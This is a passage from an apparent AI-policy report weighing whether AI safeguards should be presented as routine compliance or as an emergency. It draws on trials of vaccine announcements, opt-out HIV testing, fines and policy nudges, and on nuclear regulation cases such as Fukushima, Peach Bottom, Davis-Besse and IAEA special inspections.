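The trial would also need a check that a page of text can change opinions at all. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on humanlike descriptions of AI, checks this with a group that reads articles about severe, large-scale risks. If even such articles had no effect, finding no difference between the two frames would be very weak evidence that they affect opinion equally.

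The sample would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each wording needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If half of one group supported the requirement and 53 percent of the other did, this gives about 4,400 people per wording. Telling a 3 percent signing rate from a 4 percent one would take about 5,300. A sample the size of Battiston and colleagues' would cover both. But if only about 3,000 people returned for the second stage, as in their follow-up, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, and a smaller loss of support for a halt might escape them.

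Testing the effect on legislators would require a separate trial. Researchers could email state legislators one of two descriptions of the same bill, chosen at random, and compare how many in each group asked to see the text. ControlAI could randomly vary the opening of its briefings, but with 140 meetings split between two wordings, it would probably not detect a difference in signature rates smaller than about 24 percentage points. Neither trial would measure votes on a real bill, and few sponsors would let a researcher choose their bill's wording at random.

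## Experiments on presenting precautions as standard practice

Doctors, psychologists and economists have run experiments in which they presented a precaution as normal, optional, weakly enforced or urgent and observed how people responded. AI policy lacks a similar experiment. None of the precautions concerned AI, and most of the participants were patients, parents or survey volunteers. But several of these trials recorded what people did, which was rare in the experiments on AI messages.

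### Telling people instead of asking them

American guidelines recommend vaccinating children at 11 or 12 against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but many parents hesitate. In *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 30 clinics in North Carolina into three groups. In one group, a physician spent an hour training staff to make "announcements", brief statements that assume the parent is ready to vaccinate. In another, staff learned to start an open-ended conversation. The third group received no training.

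Over six months, vaccination of 11- and 12-year-olds rose 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones (confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7). The conversation clinics did no better than the untrained ones. Neither kind of training affected vaccination among 13- to 17-year-olds.

An announcement such as "Your child is due for three vaccines" is close to the routine frame because it presents the precaution as scheduled and unremarkable. It may have worked more by making clinicians' jobs easier than by changing parents' minds. *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* (Malo, Hall and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the 83 vaccine prescribers who took part in the training. Those who had learned announcements were more likely to report that the method saved them time, was easy to use and helped them promote the vaccine as routine care.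 An AI regulator's staff might benefit in the same way, because an inspector can ask for a standard document without first arguing about extinction.

Later trials mostly support the use of announcements, with some large reservations. *Clinician Communication Training to Increase Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Uptake* (Chandeying and Thongseiratch, 2024) pooled six American trials, including the one in North Carolina. Training in announcements raised vaccination by 9.1 percentage points on average, and training in conversations by 2.3. But effects were larger in the trials that also tracked clinicians' vaccination rates and reported back to them, so the wording probably doesn't account for all 9.1 points. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* rates the certainty of the North Carolina evidence as very low, because of possible bias and the wide margin of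 error.

Announcements have also failed with the parents who most needed persuading. *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) followed 937 infants whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines, at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Clinicians at half of the clinics learned to open with an announcement and, if the parent resisted, to switch to motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. At 19 months, the infants at these clinics were no more up to date on their vaccines than those at the other clinics. In Washington, more of them had received every vaccine on time, but this was not the case in Colorado, and the researchers had not planned to analyse the states separately.

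The trial combined two techniques, so it cannot show that announcements alone would have failed. Still, calmly assuming consent seems likely to work best on people who have no strong objection. In AI policy, these are probably legislators who have never thought much about catastrophic risk, rather than those who already dismiss it as science fiction.

Changing how a precaution is provided can affect uptake more than changing what people are told about it. *Effectiveness of a School- and Primary Care–Based HPV Vaccination Intervention* reports a French trial in which offering the vaccine at school raised coverage by 5.5 percentage points. Training family doctors and educating the adolescents had no detectable effect.

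### A test that happens unless the patient refuses

HIV testing shows even more clearly how easily people can confuse routine wording with the arrangement that comes with it. Between 2011 and 2013, staff in the emergency department of an American teaching hospital offered a rapid HIV test in one of three ways, chosen at random. I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED* (2016) gives the results for 4,800 patients:

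| Type of offer | What staff told the patient | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | That a test was available if they asked a member of staff for one | 38.0% |
| Active choice | "Would you like a test today?" | 51.3% |
| Opt-out | "You will be tested unless you decline" | 65.9% |

*Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) describes an experiment that varied the default, meaning what happens if the patient does nothing. According to the paper's description of the script, staff told all the patients that the testing was routine. That wording therefore cannot explain the 28-point difference in acceptance, and the experiment does not show whether patients accept a test more readily when staff call it routine.

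An editorial published with the results called the opt-in offer unrealistic because few clinicians would mention a test without asking whether the patient wanted it. The fairer comparison is between the opt-out offer and the direct question, where the opt-out offer's advantage was about 15 points. The opt-out offer's advantage over the opt-in offer was also smaller among the patients at highest risk of infection.

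Montoy and colleagues also offered some patients money. Ten dollars raised acceptance by 15 points, and one dollar had no overall effect. Changing the offer from opt-in to opt-out raised acceptance by 24 points. The study's 8,715 patients include the original 4,800, so the result extends the same trial and is not an independent replication. Many patients refused the test even when they had to opt out and would have received ten dollars for taking it.

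Another emergency department had a much less encouraging experience when it moved from opt-in to opt-out testing. The figures come from *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction with Emergency Department Opt-In and Opt-Out*:

| | Opt-in period | Opt-out period |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who received an offer | 27.9% | 75.8% |
| Patients who accepted the offer | 62.7% | 30.9% |
| Patients who completed the test after accepting | 99.8% | 74.6% |
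| All eligible patients tested | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Staff offered the test to far more people but tested the same share. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the department may have contributed. The fall in completed tests is the most worrying result for supporters of the routine frame. A quarter of the patients who agreed to the test in the opt-out period never had it, and a regulator who counted only agreements would have missed this.

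### Precautions as a sign of danger

Supporters of the routine frame hope that calmly presented precautions will not alarm people, while critics fear that they will reassure people too much. Research on mobile phone masts suggests that a precaution can itself alarm people. For *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts. Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate, and some also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or tightening the limits tenfold.

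People who read about any of the three precautions felt more threatened than those who did not, although the difference for one of them narrowly missed statistical significance. Wiedemann and Schütz concluded that people take a precaution as a hint that the danger might be real. Surprisingly, a sentence about scientists' doubts over the existing limits had no effect, so officials' precautions seem to have alarmed readers more than scientists' doubts did.

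A follow-up with 84 people tested a different kind of precaution, in which residents would help decide where to put masts. This precaution did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health. With so few participants, both results could easily be wrong.

Replications have had mixed results. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* cites several studies in which precautions raised perceived risk. It also mentions an experiment in which any brochure about electromagnetic fields raised it, even one with only technical facts. If that is right, people may be reacting to the subject rather than the precaution. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) looked for wording that would keep precautions from causing alarm,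 but could not reproduce the original effect in an Australian sample.

For AI, the original finding would partly answer the critics. A voter who learns that developers must check every model for help with biological weapons may start to worry about biological weapons, even if the check is presented as routine. But this can happen only if the voter hears about the check, and most people never read compliance rules. The participants in Innsbruck were also reading about a precaution for the first time, and nobody has shown that an audit would still work as a warning after being repeated every year for decades.

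### When a fine becomes a price

A safeguard can also change how people understand their choice. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), the organisational psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to imagine running a factory in a polluting industry. The firms had agreed to limit their emissions by running expensive cleaning equipment, but each could save money by secretly running it less. Only some participants were told that inspectors might catch cheats and impose a small fine.

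The threat of a small fine made people cooperate less. Participants who faced no fine were more likely to see the choice as an ethical one, and kept to the agreement. The fine made people more likely to see a business decision, in which they could weigh the cost of compliance against a small penalty they would probably avoid. Once people saw the choice this way, the size of the penalty mattered, and a strong one could make them cooperate again.

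This experiment should most trouble supporters of presenting safeguards as routine compliance, because its participants played companies that faced a compliance rule. An engineer who would never release a model that might help someone build a weapon could come to see that release as an exception with a known penalty. However, the participants were only imagining that they ran a factory, and they had no profits to lose.

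The best-known real case comes from Israel, where the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres rose steadily and settled at almost twice their earlier level, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks after introducing it, and parents went on arriving late just as often.

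Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the teacher's time. Or they may have inferred from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was three dollars. Until then, a parent who was often late didn't know how the staff might retaliate, and might have feared losing the child's place. The second explanation fits AI companies well, since a company that is unsure what a government would do about a reckless release may be more careful than one that knows the penalties.

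Fines usually don't backfire, though people often cite the day-care study, which covered only ten centres for 20 weeks, as if it showed that they generally do. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, pooled many experiments and found that punishment generally increased cooperation. In the trials of workplace inspections, too, injuries fell when inspectors could penalise violations. The problem in both the factory and the day-care study was that the penalty was so small that people could comfortably afford it.

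### When a mild measure displaces a strong one

Critics of the routine frame often argue that a mild measure reduces demand for a strong one. Behavioural scientists tested this in six experiments on climate and pension policy, published in 2019. The strong climate measure was a carbon tax of 40 dollars per ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers instead varied which policy people decided on first.

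| Participants and conditions | Supported the tax when it came alone or first | Supported it when the nudge came with it or first |
|---|---|---|
| Online sample of 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Costs emphasised, new sample | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge first, online sample | 61% | 43% |
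| Nudge first, policy school graduates | 76% | 59% |

Support for the tax fell whenever the green nudge was available, though the drops of eight or nine points in the second and third rows could have been due to chance. The pension nudge had no such effect, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have felt that the green nudge addressed climate change. On average, participants rated the green nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

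Deciding on the nudge first made people less willing to adopt the tax, but their willingness to adopt the nudge was unchanged when they decided on the tax first. An advocate who wants both a shutdown power and annual audits might therefore do better to ask for the shutdown power first.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when it came first and 60 percent when the nudge did. When participants who saw the nudge first also read that it would make only a small difference to total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72 percent. When they read instead that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, it rose to 73 percent. Telling people about the nudge's small effect did not significantly reduce support for the nudge itself, which was 82 percent without the warning and 79 percent with it. (The groups had fewer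 than 200 people each, so the true loss could be as large as 11 points.)

These results support the critics, but they also suggest a remedy. The sponsor of an AI audit bill could explain which dangers an audit would probably miss. This would sacrifice some of the reassurance that makes the routine frame attractive, but it might lose few votes.

The nudge and the tax were different policies, so the effect came from the weakness of the mild measure, not from calm wording. A strong rule written in dull language might not displace anything. The experiments also lasted only a few minutes, too short for the slower changes that supporters of modest first laws expect, such as new agencies and audit firms. The results are some reason to choose a lower probability of escalation in the earlier model of adoption and escalation, but we cannot estimate that probability from them.

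### Emergency words and direct commands

Even if calm measures can weaken demand for stronger ones, the word "emergency" may not strengthen it. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart showed people climate news in Twitter posts that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term had no effect on people's engagement with the issue, but "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did. The subject of the stories mattered more, and news about the effects of warming increased fear and reduced hope compared with news about what people were doing to stop it.

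*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Danielle Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with participants from 63 countries. Changing only the word "risk" to "emergency" in an AI campaign would probably have little effect.

The trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion seems to contradict this, but it varied the wording and pictures of advertisements for local talks instead. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) reports that Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford saw either a polite invitation or an instruction such as "don't stand by idly", with a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. The instructions got more clicks in every city, especially with the picture of flooding, even though people had said they preferred gentle messages to urgent ones.

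Both kinds of advertisement concerned the same climate emergency, so the trial compared a command with a request, not an emergency frame with a routine one. The medical trials made a similar comparison, since "Your child is due for three vaccines" and "You will be tested unless you decline" also tell people what to do instead of asking them. This directness may explain much of the success on both sides of the argument about framing, and an advocate can use it with either frame.

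Shreedhar suggests that the polite version failed because it did not match the situation. If someone asks nicely for help with an urgent crisis, people may stop believing in the crisis. Presenting AI safeguards as routine may have the same problem when the people doing it also warn of extinction. A company head who tells a newspaper that AI could kill everyone, and then presents the precautions as an ordinary filing, gives the public a reason to doubt either the warning or the claim that the precautions are routine.

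The trial measured clicks, and Shreedhar acknowledges that it could not show whether anyone went to the talks. The response also varied between cities and was weakest in Cardiff, although the objective risk of flooding was higher there.

### From patients and parents to companies and legislators

The evidence on defaults applies best to staff inside AI companies. Like a nurse with a full waiting room, an engineer preparing a release has little time and tends to follow the usual procedure. If the release process includes a biological test unless someone signs a waiver, the test will probably happen more often than if the engineer has to request it. The evidence applies less well to the company as a whole, because its lawyers can spend months on a rule and will notice that the company may decline. A government that can make the test compulsory doesn't need to rely on a default.

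The day-care study was small, but its finding that people can treat a fine as a price probably applies to companies, which already compare penalties with the cost of avoiding them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to a million dollars per violation, which a frontier developer could treat as a minor expense. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is much harder to ignore, and the cost of a recall isn't fixed in advance. This is a reason to include reserve powers in a routine regime. It also suggests leaving some doubt about how severely a regulator would respond, though companies would fairly object that they need to know the rules.

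Legislators are in a different situation from the people in these trials. A patient hears one sentence from one member of staff, whereas a legislator who hears that an AI bill is ordinary compliance will soon meet a lobbyist who calls it a threat to innovation. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) found that when people heard competing frames, the strength of the arguments mattered more than how often people heard them. Calm wording may therefore affect legislators considerably less than announcements affect parents.

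Of these experiments, the displacement experiments sampled the people closest to policymaking. Just over half of the policy school graduates had held a role that influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among them too. Their choices were still hypothetical, however, and the carbon tax would have cost them money. Most voters would not pay directly for a halt to frontier development, so a mild AI law might give them less of an excuse to stop supporting a halt. Technology companies have more to lose from a halt than voters do, and they could promote an audit law because it makes a halt seem unnecessary.

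Legislatures also have a default, since a law normally stays in force until someone repeals it. A legislature could use this to keep a mild first step from hindering later escalation. For example, an audit law could raise the required level of assurance every two years unless legislators voted to stop it. The companies would then have to find a majority to prevent each increase, instead of supporters of stronger safeguards having to win one to pass it.

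## How nuclear safety and nuclear inspections became routine

Nuclear power has a long record that can help show how years of routine checks affect a regulator's readiness to act, which short experiments cannot do. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants on a schedule for more than half a century, and regulators have sometimes had to decide whether to demand expensive changes or shut a plant down. Because nuclear disasters are rare and enormous, reactors resemble frontier AI more closely than clinics or day-care centres do. But reactors, like aircraft and factories, change much more slowly than AI models.

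### Japan's safety myth

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors. Three cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the whole plant. That same year, the regulator asked companies to check their existing reactors against the newly revised national earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's first checks showed that many parts needed strengthening. The company was supposed to finish checking by June 2009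 but moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority. By the day of the earthquake, it had added no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3, the reactors that melted down.

The regulator knew about the delay and tacitly accepted it. It had also told power companies that they did not need to consider a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for that position.

Part of the explanation is what Japanese critics call the "safety myth", the belief that a serious accident could not happen at a Japanese plant. According to the National Diet's commission, regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves so firmly to the idea that the plants were safe.

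In October 2012, TEPCO (2012) admitted that it had taken no new measures against severe accidents, which damage a reactor's core, since completing a first set in 2002. It had worried that new measures would alarm people living near its plants, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and help its opponents in court. It also had a "latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until the measures were ready. Two months later, TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) added that the company would have struggled to call a plant completely safe while recognising that the plant needed such measures.

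Suppose a company has told a town that its reactor is safe, and an engineer then finds a way to make it safer. If the company adopts the improvement, the neighbours can ask whether they were in danger before. So can a judge, or anyone who wants the reactor switched off until the work is finished. The firmer the original promise, the more trust the company loses with each improvement, in addition to the money it spends on pumps and walls. The regulator that approved the reactor has a similar problem, because a stricter rule suggests that the approval was a mistake.

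This reasoning also affected the law. Since 1992 the Japanese government had left measures against severe accidents to the power companies. When officials considered making them compulsory, the companies' federation strongly objected, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). The federation feared that a new requirement would help the plaintiffs in a lawsuit to cancel the permit for another company's plant. The voluntary measures were poor. The parliamentary commission found that some of the equipment for severe accidents was less robust than the equipment for normal operation.

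TEPCO's staff also misread warnings from abroad. In 1999 a flood caused a loss of power at the Le Blayais plant in France. In 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all power when its backup generators failed to start after a power-line fault. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. TEPCO concentrated on whether the same causes could arise at its own plants, and decided that this was unlikely. It paid little attention to what would happen if a plant lost its power or its pumps for any reason. A company that reads reports of other developers' AI incidents could easily make the same mistake, by confirming that it does not use the software that failed and investigating no further.

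Routine peer review did not help TEPCO much either. Reviewers from the World Association of Nuclear Operators visited periodically, but TEPCO did not learn from them about the measures American plants had taken after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered plants to prepare to keep reactors cool after a large explosion or fire. Workers at Fukushima had to improvise some of the same methods, such as pumping in water from fire engines and running instruments on temporary batteries. The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted the American measures, while TEPCO claims only that they might have slowed it down. Either way, this is a point in favour of urgency, because an emergency led the American regulator to demand equipment that would also have been useful in a quite different disaster.

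The safety myth is only part of the explanation, since TEPCO's managers also disliked the cost and doubted the science. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* traces their decisions using evidence from later trials. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground was 10 metres above the sea. The company's tsunami specialists started planning a seawall. In July Sakae Muto, the second-ranking manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask a society of civil engineers for more research and to keep the old, lower estimate in the meantime. The head of the specialists testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 his group proposed a joint team to work on countermeasures, but failed again. Another senior manager told prosecutors that preparing for such a high wave had seemed unrealistic.

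These details became public only between 2017 and 2019, and TEPCO had left them out of its own reports. Its confession still deserves some weight, because some of its departments had opposed it for fear of betraying former managers who might be sued. The confession is good evidence that people at TEPCO worried about admitting danger, but it cannot show that they would have built the seawall without that worry.

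Paperwork seems to have made things worse. TEPCO complained that its quality-assurance work emphasized documenting the process so much that staff became less able to propose quick improvements. Companies also reviewed the safety of each plant every ten years, originally to bring new knowledge into its design. After misconduct at one plant, government inspectors began checking these reviews on site and looking for tangible results. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), an independent inquiry into what Japan had learned, wrote that the reviews became a "repetitious routine". They even reassured TEPCO, because they showed that its reactors were no more likely to suffer core damage than foreign ones.

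Unlike the safety myth, the routine frame does not require a company to promise that nobody is in danger. Airlines regularly inspect their aircraft because parts wear out, and passengers do not take a repair as an admission of fault. Japan's power companies got into trouble by treating a passed inspection as proof of safety. An AI developer that announces that its model is safe because it passed every test may likewise find it embarrassing to ask for harder tests. It would have room to introduce them if it instead said that it tests models every few months because it expects to find new problems.

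### Strict rules as homework

The Fukushima disaster led to a much stronger regime. In 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under the old "back-check" system, the regulator had asked companies to compare existing plants with new standards and hoped they would act. A new "backfit" rule requires plants that already have permits to meet the latest standards, and the authority can order any that do not comply to stop operating.

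Backfitting can avoid the safety myth because it is based on the assumption that standards will change. When new research showed that an ancient eruption of the volcano Daisen had produced more ash than previously assumed, the authority told three plants that had already passed their safety reviews to apply again. Its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said the finding was not serious enough to stop the reactors immediately but should not be ignored. TEPCO had feared that admitting any weakness would mean a shutdown, but in this case the regulator asked for an improvement while the plants kept running.

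The authority has also been willing to stop reactors. It gave companies five years to build backup control facilities for use after a terrorist attack, and it refused when many of them asked for more time as the deadline approached. In 2020 the owner of the Sendai plant had to shut down both its reactors because the facilities were late, even though nobody had declared an emergency. The old regulator, by contrast, had let TEPCO postpone its earthquake checks by more than six years. Routine rules can therefore lead to severe measures if the regulator holds companies to its deadlines. However, Japan created the new authority only after a catastrophe, and AI safeguards are supposed to be in place before one.

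Some observers think the new regime has recreated part of the old problem. Tsuyoshi Shiina, a lawyer who had worked for the parliamentary commission, compared it to homework. The regulator sets the tasks, the company completes them, and both then regard the plant as safe. The 10-year Investigation Commission gives the example of the power-supply trucks and fire engines that plants keep on high ground for use after a disaster. Inspectors wanted them chained down so that an earthquake could not knock them over, but someone would then have to remove the chains during the disaster. The commission also found that companies avoided adding safety measures of their own because any change to a plant set off another round of reviews.

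In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the inquiry's concluding chapter, Suzuki argues that this is producing a "new 'safety myth'". If companies do only what the regulator assigns, the regulator has to think of every possible hazard itself, and the next disaster may come from one it missed. Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them, much as they do in a safety case.

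This criticism should be discounted somewhat. It rests partly on interviews with TEPCO executives, whose company has to pay for the homework, and with former American regulators, one of whom complained that the authority was "killing the industry". Suzuki recommends closer dialogue, but private discussions between Japanese companies and officials helped to weaken the rules before 2011. The inquiry also does not try to show that Japanese reactors are more dangerous than they were, and they now have better defences against tsunamis and power failures. However, the homework regime may be unable to detect an unfamiliar hazard, which would be a bigger weakness in AI, where new abilities can appear with each model.

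American nuclear law also lets the NRC tighten rules without saying that existing plants are unsafe. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the inquiry that the law distinguishes "adequate protection", which every plant must have, from "safety enhancement". The NRC can require an enhancement if it shows that the benefits outweigh the costs.

The regulator has to estimate the benefit of preventing something that may never have happened. TEPCO's safety designers believed that they could not justify expensive defences against earthquakes and tsunamis until they had reliable methods for calculating the probability of these events, and those methods took a long time to develop. Nobody has such methods for an AI catastrophe. If AI law required a similar calculation for every new safeguard, companies could use the uncertainty to delay the most important ones.

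### Peer pressure at American plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants alongside government inspections. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this system through more than a hundred interviews. The title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the companies' main motive, which was that a disaster at the worst plant could ruin all of them.

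INPO routinely reviews each plant, roughly every two years. A team of about twenty people, some on loan from other companies, spends two weeks there. INPO discourages box-ticking and wants its teams to watch how people work. It then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, and those with poor grades have to explain themselves to their peers. The industry's insurer charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. An AI audit could copy these incentives without mentioning catastrophe, although AI companies, which are few and compete fiercely, might be less willing than regional power companies to share their weaknesses.

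Rees describes a transformation in safety, and the available figures are mostly consistent with that. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and by the early 2000s it had none. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. Plants produced 56 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent two decades later.

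INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies gained experience. Companies also have a financial reason to do well on these measures, since they lose money whenever a reactor stops. The measures are weaker evidence about expensive precautions against very rare accidents. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, complained that some safety issues the NRC considered a high priority had remained open for nearly twenty years.

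The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test of whether peer pressure can lead to stronger action. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter about the plant to a committee of its owner's board. Austin, the owner's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it shows a private system in unusual detail. The table combines the letter with the NRC's account.

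| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| January 1986 | INPO tells him that the plant has received a 5, the worst grade |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises ineffective management and "a sense of complacency" |
| November 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 24 March 1987 | The NRC hears that control-room operators have been sleeping on duty |
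| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects again and returns the plant to grade 5 |

Peach Bottom kept running for more than two years after INPO's first warning, including the period when it had the worst possible grade, though people often cite the plant as proof of INPO's power. INPO and the NRC had correctly identified bad management and repeatedly told the chief executive about it. The NRC had also noticed that managers focused more on compliance than on the causes of their problems, but had not stopped them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, the NRC finally acted on a tip.

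The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant had slept or been inattentive on various shifts for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. A week after learning of this, the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the plant's one operating reactor. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not have to prove that one was coming. According to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the legal ground was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. A similar standard would suit AI law, since a regulator could stop a careless developer without first establishing how likely a catastrophe is.

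The years of routine reviews became much more useful after the shutdown. When the owner tried to blame the operators, Pate could show the board that the same problems had recurred in 1984, 1985, 1986 and 1987, and he argued that they originated in head office. Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC did not let the plant restart until April 1989, and the shutdown cost the owner about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO's records made it much harder for the company to make only superficial repairs, although they did not cause the shutdown.

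INPO's secrecy may partly explain the delay. Companies are probably franker when their grades stay private, but people living near Peach Bottom could not demand action over a grade they did not know about. If AI auditors reported only to the companies and a regulator, a whistleblower might again be the first to prompt action.

Peach Bottom had another sleeping scandal two decades later, this time among its security guards. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes that the NRC left both reactors running and in February 2008 issued a "White" finding, one of the milder grades on a colour-coded scale. It compares this to a penalty for an overdue library book. The milder response was partly reasonable, because guards do not operate the reactor. But a scale with several mild grades also gives a regulator options short of a shutdown, and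 these are usually more comfortable to choose.

### The order the NRC did not issue

Early in 2001, workers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in some of the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would shoot out of the hole. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have the problem to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling at the end of March 2002.

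NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by 31 December. FirstEnergy argued that the risk was small, and the NRC agreed to a compromise date of 16 February. In March, workers repairing the cracked nozzles discovered that acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about as thick as a pencil still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge.

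The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had played a large part in the decision. He also found that staff had in effect demanded proof of danger, although the law allowed them to act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed these findings. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that the NRC's routine inspections had given an incomplete picture of the plant, which the NRC regarded as a good performer. One sign of trouble was that rust had been clogging some air filters so quickly that workers changed them every other day instead of once a month. The workers had got used to this, much as engineers got used to damaged seals on the space shuttle in Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster.

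The NRC applied the same legal standard at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse but reached different decisions. At Peach Bottom the problem was sleeping operators, which is easy to understand and which no calculation can make acceptable. At Davis-Besse the danger was a crack that nobody had yet seen, so the company could dispute its probability. The company could also argue that a full inspection was already due in three months, so an immediate shutdown would be an expensive way to learn the same thing slightly earlier. A scheduled check can therefore be used as an argument against an urgent one. If an AI developer's annual audit were due in March, the company would have a similar reason to resist stopping a suspicious model in December.

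Still, the NRC's pressure brought the inspection forward by about six weeks while the lining was getting weaker. The case also shows why inspections are worth doing even when the suspected fault seems unlikely, since workers found the hole while dealing with cracks. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, far more than the company could have saved by waiting.

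### Special inspections that almost never happen

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that governments are not secretly using them to make weapons. During routine inspections, its inspectors visit sites that a government has declared, where they count nuclear material, check seals and collect camera recordings. Under the standard agreement, the agency can also request a "special inspection", which may extend to undeclared sites, if it considers the information from the government and from routine inspections inadequate.

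Iraq showed why the IAEA might need the power to carry out special inspections. Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at an Iraqi nuclear centre and had no complaint about it, while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections.

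Histories of the IAEA record only two requests for special inspections since then. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one to clear up a small, undeclared plutonium experiment under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The request embarrassed nobody still in power. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea, because its measurements suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and the following month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States calmed the crisis but postponed the inspection. It never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

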